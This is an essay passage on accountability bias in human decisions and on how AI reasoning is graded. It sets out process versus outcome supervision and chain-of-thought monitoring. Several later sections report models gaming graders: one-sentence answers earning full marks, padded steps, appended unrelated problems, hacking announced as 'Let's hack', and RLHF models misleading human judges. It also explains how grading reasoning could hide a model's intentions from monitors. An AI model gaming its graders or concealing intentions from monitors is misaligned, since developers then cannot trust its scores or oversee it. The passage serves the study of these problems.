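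Across 27 studies in which people could perceive at least one attribute directly, Frederick and colleagues found no significant decoy effect and one significant effect in the opposite direction. In that study, the share of people choosing Volvic spring water fell from 70 to 52 percent when they could also choose a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water. The researchers suggest that a bad product can make a good one that resembles it less appealing.

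These results are a problem for the idea that decoys work by supplying an argument. Anyone can see that a fresh orange is better than a mouldy one, and "mine was better than the mouldy one" is as good an argument as "mine had a higher rating". Frederick and colleagues offer other explanations, which depend on numbers. Consider three cars:

- 25 miles per gallon for $25,000
- 35 miles per gallon for $35,000
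- 36 miles per gallon for $42,000

Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 per extra mile per gallon, and moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, so the second looks like a bargain compared with the third. People can't make this calculation for grape and cherry.

Connolly and colleagues reply to such explanations that all their groups saw the same numbers, so the warning about regret shouldn't have removed the decoy effect if the numbers alone produced it. This is a fair point, though the warning may also have made people think harder and become less impressed by an apparent bargain. The evidence is consistent with both causes operating. The numbers may make the options easy to compare, and the need for a reason may tempt people to rely on that comparison.

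Defenders of the decoy effect say that Frederick and colleagues tested it under the wrong conditions. Simonson argued in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* (2014) that a decoy can't be expected to matter when people have stronger grounds for choosing or are unlikely to notice that one option beats another. That seems right about Kool-Aid. Even if people split evenly between cherry and grape, individuals may not be undecided, because half may love cherry and half may love grape. Simonson maintains that the effect often appears in well-designed studies and in real life, particularly when price is one of the attributes.

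According to *Testing the asymmetric dominance effect and its explanations*, Yang and Lynn also failed to reproduce the effect in 2014. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who first described it in 1982, replied with conditions that a fair test must meet. According to Rath et al., in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, Trendl and colleagues met all these conditions in a 2021 experiment with films and still found an effect of precisely zero. Rath et al. propose another, overlooked condition, that the decoy must really be worse than one option and not the other. Films are hard to rank this way because some people may like the supposedly inferior one. But each added condition reduces the number of real choices in which we should expect the effect.

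The dispute has narrowed since then. Rath's *Source of Asymmetry in Asymmetric Dominance* describes a consensus that the effect is robust when people read numbers, but says results with perceptual options are inconsistent. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) also treats the scope of the effect as an open question.

Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that researchers had shown the effect only where people are nearly indifferent between the main options, which is where it matters least. Suppose a decoy moves 8 people in every 100 from an option worth $100 to them to one worth $98. The average loss is 16 cents a person. If accountability doubled the number who switched, the average loss would still be only 32 cents.

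The direct tests of accountability therefore apply best to decisions laid out as a table, such as a hiring scorecard or a comparison of supplier bids. People often have to explain such decisions. Candidates who look equal on a scorecard may still differ greatly, but neither the decoy nor the audience would show which one is better.

### Accountable people at work

*Do the Right Thing* tested accountability among working advertising staff, who had experience and knew the people they answered to. They first gave their private judgement of 12 advertisements, then saw research data of varying usefulness and predicted how much consumers would like each advertisement. When they expected to answer for their predictions, research and account staff, whose supervisors favour numbers, relied more on the data, while creative staff, whose supervisors favour empathy and personal judgement, relied on it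 less.

In this setting, having an audience made each group lean further toward its own department's way of deciding, rather than making one particular bias worse. This could help or harm, depending on whether the data was good. Accountability also made people more confident regardless of how accurate they were, whereas it reduced overconfidence in Tetlock and Kim's 1987 experiment.

When the research was uninformative, accountable advertising staff relied more on their own judgement. This was better than the dilution experiments would lead us to expect, because the accountable students who read about Robert's tennis let it change their predictions. Experience may have taught the staff that research can be worthless. They had also made their own judgement before seeing the data, so they may have been defending a view they had already formed, as the theory by Tetlock and colleagues predicts.

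Among the internal auditors in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, accountability affected both how often dilution occurred and how strong it was. Varying the level in the organisation to which the auditors would report made no significant difference, so a more senior audience doesn't seem to matter much, at least in a laboratory task. Since earlier studies of auditors found no effect, this study is too weak a basis for claiming that the students' extra dilution carries over to professionals.

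The survey of German public managers by Artinger and colleagues shows how often managers believe they choose defensively, but not how much accountability contributes to those choices. All of them had superiors, so the survey offers no comparison with similar managers who answered to no one. Some of their defensive decisions may also have come from a fear of punishment that would remain even if no one asked for an explanation.

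Hall and colleagues found 57 workplace studies of accountability published since 1998 and describe the results as mixed. Some earlier researchers had linked accountability to more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations, while others had linked it to higher job satisfaction and greater tension. These outcomes are so different that averaging them would be of little use to an employer.

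### A study that could settle it

The best-supported conclusion is that having to justify a choice doesn't eliminate the decoy effect when people choose between rows of numbers. Simonson, Slaughter and colleagues, and Connolly and colleagues all found the effect in people who expected to explain themselves. The evidence that accountability makes the effect larger is weaker, because only some of the comparisons are significant. People may plausibly apply a lower standard to arguments meant for others, but the evidence is mainly what students wrote after they had chosen.

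A decisive experiment would need far more people. Suppose accountability really does raise the favoured option's share from 68 to 76 percent, as Connolly's figures suggest. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent level of significance, researchers would need

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.68 \times 0.32 + 0.76 \times 0.24)}{(0.76 - 0.68)^2} \approx 490$$

people in each group, about six times as many as Connolly and colleagues had.

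The experimenters should include a control group that sees no decoy, and vary separately whether participants must give reasons and whether someone will judge them. They should present some options in numbers and others in pictures. They could use real job candidates whose later performance is on record, as Slaughter and colleagues did, and include pairs in which one candidate turned out much better. This would show whether people who lean toward the defensible option choose worse, which Simonson couldn't test because his beer choices were hypothetical.

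Experimenters could also test the motive by telling some participants in advance that the audience won't accept "it beat the third option" as a reason. If accountable people choose the favoured option because they can defend it, fewer of them should choose it after this announcement, and the announcement should make much less difference to people who aren't accountable to anyone. If the third option, the decoy, instead changes how good the other options look, the announcement should have little effect on either group.

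## Three views on grading an AI model's reasoning

An employer who worries that staff will pick whatever is easiest to defend can change what the audience asks about. The developers of a language model have more control, because they also decide what the grader reads. Researchers disagree about whether the grader should read the chain of thought. Some want it to score every step. Others want it to score only the result, so that the chain of thought remains a useful record of what the model was doing. A third group would reward reasoning that a less capable checker can verify.

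### Judging a plan before it works

The case for scoring steps draws heavily on *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that was working on how AI could review scientific literature. People often trust a plan before they have seen it work. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and how it would deploy. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for similar reasons.

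Many important decisions have to be made before anyone can see the results. A developer training a model to predict a vaccine's effects decades from now has no results to train it on, though she has plenty for predictions about the next half hour. Ought worried that AI trained only on results would become much better at keeping people watching videos than at advising governments. It proposed splitting a long task into short ones that a person can judge separately. For instance, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system would search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that weren't, and summarise the rest.

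Ought's other reason was that a model trained on results learns whatever raises the measure of those results. Suppose a developer trains a business adviser on decisions that turned out to make money. If falsifying the accounts raises measured profit, training favours that too. Ought's alternative is to train the adviser on decisions that a human supervisor approves in advance, using AI tools to help examine them. The adviser is then not rewarded for the profit figures, so it gains nothing by falsifying them. Holden Karnofsky also wrote about the idea. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, he got it mainly from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and some people now call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

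Ought argues that measures of results don't fully separate what seems good from what is good. A supervisor's approval can fail in the same way. A manager who approves a candidate because "she beat the other one on everything" is also judging before the results are known. Ought's proposal therefore depends on people being better at judging a small step than a whole decision, which is plausible for a search through medical studies but less obvious for a foreign policy. Ought also concedes that a system trained as a whole on one measure will nearly always score better on that measure.

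### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision at DeepMind, using grade-school word problems. The researchers trained one version of a model to imitate worked solutions written by people. They count this as supervising the process because the model is given every step to copy. Another version wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated this.

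The second version sometimes reached the right answer through nonsensical reasoning, and a program that compares only final answers gives such solutions full marks. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12.

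To see how common such solutions were, the researchers had people check the steps of 200 solutions from each version that reached the right answer. They also trained two graders. One learned to predict from each step whether the final answer would be right, and the other learned from people's judgements of whether the steps so far were correct. The table shows how often each version gave a wrong answer, and how often its solutions with right answers contained a wrong step.

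| Training | Rule for choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate people's solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Learn from own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitate people's solutions | Grader trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Learn from own solutions with right answers | Grader trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
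| Imitate, then learn from a grader trained on final answers | The same grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitate, then learn from a grader trained on steps | The same grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows support the argument for supervising the process. The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one trained only on answers reasoned badly more often. The size of the difference is uncertain because the raters checking the steps often disagreed. If a step counts as wrong only when both raters say so, the rate of bad reasoning is 7.9 percent for the version trained only on answers and 4.8 percent for the other. If one rater is enough, the rates are 31.7 and 18.0 percent.

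The last two rows support that argument less, because the grader trained on people's judgements of steps did no better than the one trained on final answers. The scores from the grader trained on final answers matched people's labels for individual steps 85 percent of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be special to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other settings bad behaviour can help. For example, an assistant may get higher ratings from its users by manipulating them.

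They advise supervising results when a reliable and complete measure exists, and supervising the process otherwise. Supervising the process requires people to understand the task. A developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring the power consumption and area of the result, but judging each decision would take detailed expertise in chip design. Uesato and colleagues also caution that the written steps may not match the computation inside the model, so fewer errors in those steps don't prove that the model reasons better.

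### 800,000 judgements of steps

The best-known evidence for scoring steps comes from OpenAI. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition-level mathematics problems and paid people to label the steps. They ended up with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, which they used to train a grader. The grader estimates the probability $p_i$ that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the probability that all of them are:

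$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If ten steps each score 0.98, their product is about 0.82. If one step scores 0.05 instead, the product drops to about 0.04, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

They tested the grader by having the model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems and letting the grader pick one. The picked solution had the right answer for 78.2 percent of the problems. The grader also beat one trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. This is mildly reassuring, because a grader that gave its highest scores to polished nonsense would have had more nonsense to choose from as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing from 100 solutions, the step-trained grader got 72.9 percent right and the answer-trained one 63.8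 percent. The answer-trained grader had learned from a different and much larger set of solutions, so the two aren't directly comparable, but smaller experiments with identical data gave the same ranking.

Lightman and colleagues didn't use the grader's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. The 78 percent result therefore shows that a step grader is good at choosing among solutions a model would have written anyway, but not what the model would write after many rounds of training to please that grader.

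The researchers did take some care over persuasive errors. They mostly gave labellers solutions that the current grader scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and they retrained the grader as new labels came in. A wrong answer meant that the grader had overrated at least one step, so labelling these solutions improved the grader more. In the smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. However, this method mostly misses errors that still lead to a right answer. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. Such an error would rarely reach a labeller, because only about 14 percent of the labelled solutions ended correctly.

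Lightman and colleagues say that supervising steps encourages a model to "follow a process endorsed by humans", and they consider it inherently safer than relying on results. The labellers' standard was a little different from sound reasoning. They had to mark a step as negative unless it was correct, reasonable and appropriate, and contained only calculations they could easily check, so a correct step with a difficult calculation counted as negative. This probably does little harm in mathematics, since a model can usually split a long calculation into shorter ones. But the labels reward ease of checking as well as soundness, just as people who choose the most defensible option favour what their audience can easily check.

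### How much developers rely on it now

In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI hoped the method would be "both more performant and more aligned" than supervising results, but said nobody knew whether it would work beyond mathematics. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, still treat that as an open question for fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut.

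Meanwhile, developers have mostly chosen to grade results instead. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) say that the training of reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, relies heavily on reinforcement learning from results. Step graders remain in use, and Liu and colleagues find that they often work better than graders of whole solutions for picking the best of several solutions or guiding a search. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where rewards for results sometimes work better and models can learn to exploit step graders badly, as later experiments confirmed. Liu and colleagues think the step scores may be too noisy because developers have too few labelled steps.

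Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, offer a theoretical reason to doubt that step labels are necessary. Suppose a developer has $n$ solutions of $H$ steps each and knows only the total score of each solution. She can estimate a score for every kind of step by choosing values that add up as closely as possible to the known totals. Jia and colleagues prove that if she uses these estimates to predict how well some new model would score, her error is, with high probability, at most proportional to

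$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C$ measures how much more often the new model takes any particular step than the solutions she learned from do, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of scoring rules she considers, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. If solutions become twice as long, she needs eight times as many for the same accuracy. That is a large increase, but researchers had feared that the number might grow exponentially with length.

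The theorem, though, is about scoring well, not reasoning soundly. It assumes that the total is the sum of the steps' true scores, so a step is worth whatever it adds to the total. In the marble problem, crossing out the 6s helped produce a right answer, and the proof gives no reason to mark that step down. Developers who care only about answers can take the theorem as a reason to save money on step labels, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants the reasoning itself to be right.

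### Leaving the chain of thought ungraded

Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere, have a different reason for not scoring the chain of thought, which is that they want to monitor it. A separate program can scan a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, and block its actions or pass them to a person for review. Models that exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack" first, and a monitor that reads this can catch cases it would miss by looking only at the model's actions.

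Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why such a monitor can work: models tend to write down what they are doing even when they don't need to, and on hard tasks they mostly have to. Almost all leading language models are transformers, which process each word through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an earlier one only if the model writes it down and then reads it as part of its text. So any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, much as a person multiplying two long numbers needs paper. Some relevant reasoning may still stay out of the text, and Korbak and colleagues say that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

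When developers reward only results, a chain of thought affects the reward only through the result it leads to, so a model isn't penalised for writing "Let's hack". If a grader penalised those words, training would make them less common but might not reduce the hacking, and experiments have tested whether it does. Korbak and colleagues therefore worry about any direct scoring of the chain of thought, including for valid steps, brevity, style or inoffensive language.

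Grading a model's intentions seems riskier than grading its arithmetic. A model can satisfy a grader of arithmetic by doing the arithmetic properly, and may get the answer wrong if it leaves out a step, but it can leave bad intentions out of its reasoning without that risk. Korbak and colleagues don't draw this distinction, but they allow that scoring steps might make models reason more safely. They say developers could reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning in return for a dramatic improvement in behaviour. They and the supporters of step scoring thus disagree mainly about how much behaviour would improve and how much readability would be lost.

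Leaving the chain of thought unscored doesn't fully protect it. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look good can affect the reasoning too. Heavy training on results alone might also make the reasoning drift away from readable English. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the largest current scales does not appear to have weakened monitoring much, though OpenAI is assessing a practice it depends on.

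Who sees the reasoning also matters. Korbak and colleagues considered asking developers to show chains of thought to the public, who could then report problems. They made no recommendation for or against it, because companies afraid of lawsuits or bad publicity might train the reasoning to look safe.

OpenAI has turned this position into a guideline. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document their safety precautions before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should have no access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, and graders should penalise models that try to exploit their testing environment. Models would then lose reward for their actions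 rather than their written reasoning.

Developers sometimes show chains of thought to graders by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI training runs in which this happened, and Anthropic has had similar accidents. OpenAI still relies on chains of thought. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, it counts a model that writes down its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out.

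### Reasoning that a weaker checker can follow

People may soon be unable to judge the reasoning of the most capable models well enough to score it. Some researchers therefore want to train models to write solutions that a weaker but trusted checker can verify. Recchia and colleagues describe the theory, which calls the model the prover and the checker the verifier. In a good arrangement, a suitable prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer, and no prover can convince it of a wrong one.

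An audience that rejects anything unfamiliar lacks the first property, and one that falls for fluent nonsense lacks the second. Unlike researchers who score steps with a fixed grader, those using this approach also try to improve the verifier. They train it on solutions from a prover rewarded for convincing it of wrong answers, so that it learns to tell wrong solutions from right ones. On grade-school mathematics, this training made explanations easier to check but slightly reduced accuracy.

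Debate is a related proposal in which two models argue in front of a weaker judge. Its supporters think honest arguments have an advantage because refuting a false claim is usually easier than defending it. Recchia and colleagues describe how this could go wrong when a model has to predict the next word in an unfinished document. The model's best guess may rest on thousands of small statistical patterns that it can't put into words. If another word is easier to argue for, training by debate might reward "the more defensible rather than the more accurate answer".

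That is nearly a definition of justifiability bias, though Recchia and colleagues offer it as an argument, not an experimental finding. They expect the problem wherever a model recognises patterns better than it can explain them. People have the same difficulty. A nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse, but can't say why, may report only that the chart is normal, because she can defend that. Requiring reasoning that others can check doesn't help her or the patient unless someone can turn her hunch into evidence.

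### The accountable person and the graded model

The three approaches give a model different audiences, but comparing any of them with the audiences people face requires some care. The table lists the main points of comparison.

| | Accountable person | Graded model | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Someone who expects to explain a choice | A model whose text receives a score | Partly, because the model need not expect anything |
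| Who judges | A boss, a class or an interviewer | A person, a program, a reward model or another language model | Yes, especially if the person knows the audience's views |
| What earns approval | An account the audience accepts, or a good result | Whatever the grader scores highly | Yes, if both judges accept similar weak arguments |
| When the demand arrives | Before or after the person forms a view | After the model has written something, and it affects what the model writes later | Mostly not |
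| What a bad account costs | Embarrassment, blame, perhaps a job | The word choices behind it become less probable | In effect but not in kind |

The two cases are most alike in what gets approval. Someone who defends a purchase by pointing to the decoy and a model that fills its reasoning with careful-looking steps both benefit when the judge doesn't look closely enough. The remedy also looks similar, since a better-informed judge removes the benefit in both cases.

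The comparison with human accountability is weakest on timing. In Tetlock's experiments, a warning helped only if it came before people read the evidence. A score always comes after the model has written the text, but it still works because it affects the next solution. Training may also exert more pressure than any audience, because a warning changes how one person thinks for an hour or so, while training repeats the pressure over huge numbers of solutions.

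The students whose confidential notes leaned toward their partner's views are a closer parallel. Scoring only a model's answers can also shape reasoning that no grader reads, but this happens because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answers, not because of an attempt to see the issue as someone else would.

The results on process and outcome also differ between people and models. In the forecasting tournament, people held accountable for their process wrote the most persuasive justifications but made less accurate forecasts than people held accountable for results. In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, the models that imitated people's solutions were about as accurate as the others and reasoned better. But the forecasters' justifications went to readers who couldn't yet know what would happen, while the people checking the mathematics had a reference solution.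 How well the judge can check the work may matter more than whether a person or a model produced it.

Some of these researchers themselves compare models with people. Ought describes its work as part of a wider effort to build institutions that decide well when nobody can see the outcome. Jia and colleagues liken feedback on steps to the way people teach, and feedback on results to learning a game by playing it. Recchia and colleagues come closest to the concerns of the accountability experiments. They expect harder questions to leave judges less certain and more inclined to trust arguments that are fluent or fit what the judges already believe, which would give a model more to gain from questionable reasoning.

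## Whether graders reward sound steps or steps that look sound

How much a model gains from questionable reasoning depends on how often its grader accepts that reasoning, compared with how often it accepts sound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound, 30 percent contain an obvious flaw, and 20 percent contain a flaw in a step that looks right. The grader accepts 90 percent of the sound solutions, 10 percent of the obviously flawed ones and 80 percent of the plausible but flawed ones. After training, the model writes the three kinds of solution in the proportions found among the accepted ones, and the grader scores a new batch.

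Of every 100 solutions in the first round, the grader accepts 45 sound ones, 3 visibly flawed ones and 16 plausible ones. Sound solutions are 45 of those 64, or 70 percent. In general, if $p_i$ is the share of one kind of solution at the start and $a_i$ is the rate at which the grader accepts it, its share after $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{p_i\,a_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j^{\,n}}$$

After ten rounds, 89 percent of the solutions are sound. Suppose the grader is slightly laxer and accepts 95 percent of the plausible flaws, with everything else unchanged.

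| Rounds of training | Sound solutions, grader accepts 80% of plausible flaws | Sound solutions, grader accepts 95% of plausible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 67% |
| 2 | 76% | 69% |
| 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 30 | 99% | 33% |

With the laxer grader, the model improves for two rounds because the visibly flawed solutions disappear. Then it gets worse, and after 17 rounds fewer than half of its solutions are sound. The grader's scores don't show this decline, since it accepts 67 percent of the solutions in the first round and 93 percent after 30 rounds.

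The kind of solution that the grader accepts at the highest rate eventually takes over, even if it starts out rare and its rate is only slightly higher. The grader's overall accuracy matters much less. On the first batch, the stricter grader judges 76 percent of solutions correctly and the laxer one 73 percent, and a developer comparing these figures might well choose the cheaper grader.

The example is simplified. Real training adjusts the probabilities of words, so a model can start writing in ways that appeared nowhere in the first batch, and the acceptance rates can change as it does. Developers can also stop training early or retrain the grader. Sound solutions also vary, and if the grader accepts 99 percent of the ones that are clearly written, those will win out over solutions with plausible flaws. Selection also requires some sound solutions to start with. If 1 percent of the solutions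 were sound and the rest had plausible flaws, even the stricter grader would need about 40 rounds to make half of them sound.

### What moves a step grader's score

To find out what step graders respond to, Tiwari and colleagues made thousands of edits to solved mathematics problems and compared the scores before and after. Some edits changed only the wording. Others made the solution no longer match the question, or damaged the reasoning itself. In one problem, Jeff walks 3 miles to work and back five times a week. The researchers changed the question to 8 miles and seven times a week but left the solution starting from 3 miles. In other cases they paired a solution with an unrelated question, deleted the question, or inserted a baseless assumption. GPT-4o wrote and checked the edits, and the researchers inspected the cases with the largest changes in score.

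The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the Qwen and Skywork graders. The Qwen grader looks for the first error, and the Skywork grader estimates the chance of success.

| Edit | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
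| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Baseless assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording the steps barely changed the graders' scores, which is what a developer would want. Damaging the reasoning had uneven effects. The Qwen grader usually caught a baseless assumption, but the Skywork grader usually didn't. The paper is unclear about steps paired with an unrelated question. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork grader reliably penalised the mismatch while the Qwen grader largely missed it, but their averages point slightly the other way.

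They conclude that these graders detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning. The table supports a weaker claim, since a pure fluency detector would not have marked down the solutions with mismatched numbers. The Skywork grader's scores are also partly defensible, because it estimates the chance that the final answer is right, and a baseless assumption doesn't change that chance if the rest of the solution never uses it. But a developer who wants sound steps would still be training the model to leave such assumptions in.

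Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had already found that deleting the question has a small effect, in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They had a small Llama model write eight solutions to each problem and used a grader to pick one. Without a grader, the model got 24.8 percent of problems right on average across four sets of mathematics problems. The researchers then changed what the grader could see.

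| What the grader saw | Right answers, grader of whole solutions | Right answers, grader of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Full solution, no question | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Full solution, another problem's question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The graders kept about three quarters of their usefulness without knowing the question. Xu and colleagues infer that graders check whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it follows from the question.

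That may be right, but a competent human marker would produce a similar table. Solutions usually repeat the facts they use, so a teacher could mark most solutions without the question sheet. With the wrong sheet, she would find every solution wrong and have no basis for choosing one, so she would do about as well as chance, as the graders did. A solution can be coherent but unsound if it misreads the question and then reasons consistently from the misreading. A grader without the question can't catch that, which may be why it scored two or three points lower.

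Graders can also miss a contradiction within a single step. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2025) gives the example of a solution that states $5 \le x \le -5$. No number satisfies this, but a step grader scored the step 0.973, and the solution reached a wrong answer. The inequality looks like an ordinary range from −5 to 5 written backwards, which is the kind of flaw that the stricter and laxer graders in the made-up example disagree about.

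Song and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that graders pick up such habits from their training data, because the people or programs that label steps favour certain phrases, lengths and styles. They labelled a set of high-scoring bad steps by hand and found patterns of activity inside the grader that were unusually strong on those steps. When they adjusted the scores to remove their influence, the grader chose correct solutions more often, while adjusting for random patterns had little effect. So the grader was responding partly to something other than soundness. This experiment, like the one by Xu and colleagues, used graders to choose among solutions and didn't train a model on their scores.

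### Training on step scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained a model this way. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for secondary-school students. The researchers recorded how often the model's answers were right, but the reward depended only on the step grader's score.

With a small version of the Skywork grader, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3 to 4 percent. With the Qwen grader, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0 percent. (In their abstract, Tiwari and colleagues describe the scores as above 0.9, which doesn't match the figure for the Skywork grader in the body of the paper.)

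A higher score with no more right answers could still mean better reasoning that fails at the end. To check, the researchers took the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 contest, which it hadn't trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. If the Skywork grader had been rewarding the mathematics, the scores should have stayed the same. The untrained model averaged 0.246, the trained model 0.641, and the reworded solutions 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared with the original wording is

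$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43 percent to style and the other 57 percent to content. The model hardly ever solved anything, so "content" can't mean correct solutions. They describe what the model learned to write as elaborate but flawed, and a grader may give some credit for ambitious-looking mathematics however it is worded. So 43 percent probably underestimates how much of the gain had nothing to do with sound reasoning.

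The same test shows a weakness in the editing experiment. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the Skywork grader's score by only 0.02 on average, but rewording the trained model's solutions lowered it by 0.17. Style seemed to have little effect on the score until training produced a style that raised it. Some of the difference may be because the editing experiment used a larger version of the grader.

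The model that trained on the Qwen grader's scores ended up answering every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so it earned full marks. The overall score under this grader is the lowest score of any step, and adding a step can never raise it:

$$\min(r_1, \dots, r_n, r_{n+1}) \le \min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

If a grader just counts mistakes, a model that has written one safe sentence can only lower its score by continuing. An employee whose manager counts only mistakes has a similar reason to do very little.

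Tiwari and colleagues also searched automatically for text strings that raise the score a grader gives a flawed solution when added to it. They found that some graders are much easier to fool this way than others.

These results show that a model can earn very high step scores with worthless reasoning. They don't show that the graders preferred it to sound reasoning, because the model wrote almost no sound reasoning. The problems were far too hard for a model of its size, as in the case where 1 percent of solutions are sound. Developers also seldom reward step scores alone, and even a small reward for right answers would have made the one-sentence reply a bad strategy whenever the model could solve some of the problems. An experiment on problems that the model solves half the time would be better evidence about ordinary training.

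### Needless steps and missing steps

The empty sentence is one of several tricks that depend on how a developer combines step scores. The table compares four rules for combining them, using made-up scores of 0.9 for each sound or harmless step and 0.2 for the bad step.

| What the model writes | Sum | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
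| Three sound steps and a bad one | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The same flawed solution with six needless correct steps | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| One harmless opening sentence | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Adding up the scores makes a padded, flawed solution look better than a sound one. Averaging lets padding hide most of the damage from a bad step. Taking the lowest score stops padding but puts an empty sentence level with a sound solution, and multiplying puts it ahead. (Lightman and colleagues multiplied step scores, but only to choose among finished solutions, so the model had no chance to learn to write less.)

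Researchers have seen most of these tricks during training. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the reward included the average step score, models split simple operations into unnecessary steps to raise the proportion of correct ones. When the reward for each step shrank as the number of steps grew, they wrote the whole solution as a single step. Some also added a different problem to the end of their answers. The grader evaluated that problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task was close to zero.

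*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write more and more steps of general thinking and fewer attempts at a solution, because thinking steps scored well and the training method added up the scores. Under another method, which happened to penalise solutions with more steps, the model wrote one very long step, and in a third case it wrote none. *Stop Summation* recommends using the lowest score instead of the sum, but the collapse that Tiwari and colleagues observed shows that using the lowest score also has a weakness.

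A model that is learning to grade can also pad its critiques. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching critiques written by people. When they counted only how many of the human points it covered, the model wrote a great many critiques. They changed the measure, but after longer training the model began repeating the same critique. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

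Needless steps closely match justifiability bias, because each is correct and easy to defend by itself. Their main drawback is length, though, because the steps are still sound. They are also easy to notice. Researchers found most of these tricks because accuracy dropped or the output looked absurd, and they could then change the scoring rule. A flaw that looks right to both the developers and the grader is much harder to find.

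### People with three minutes to judge

Such flaws can fool people too, even those trying to get the answer right. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a sample of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the main model on the reward model's scores. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes a model right more often or just more convincing.

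In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long article and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements. Nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

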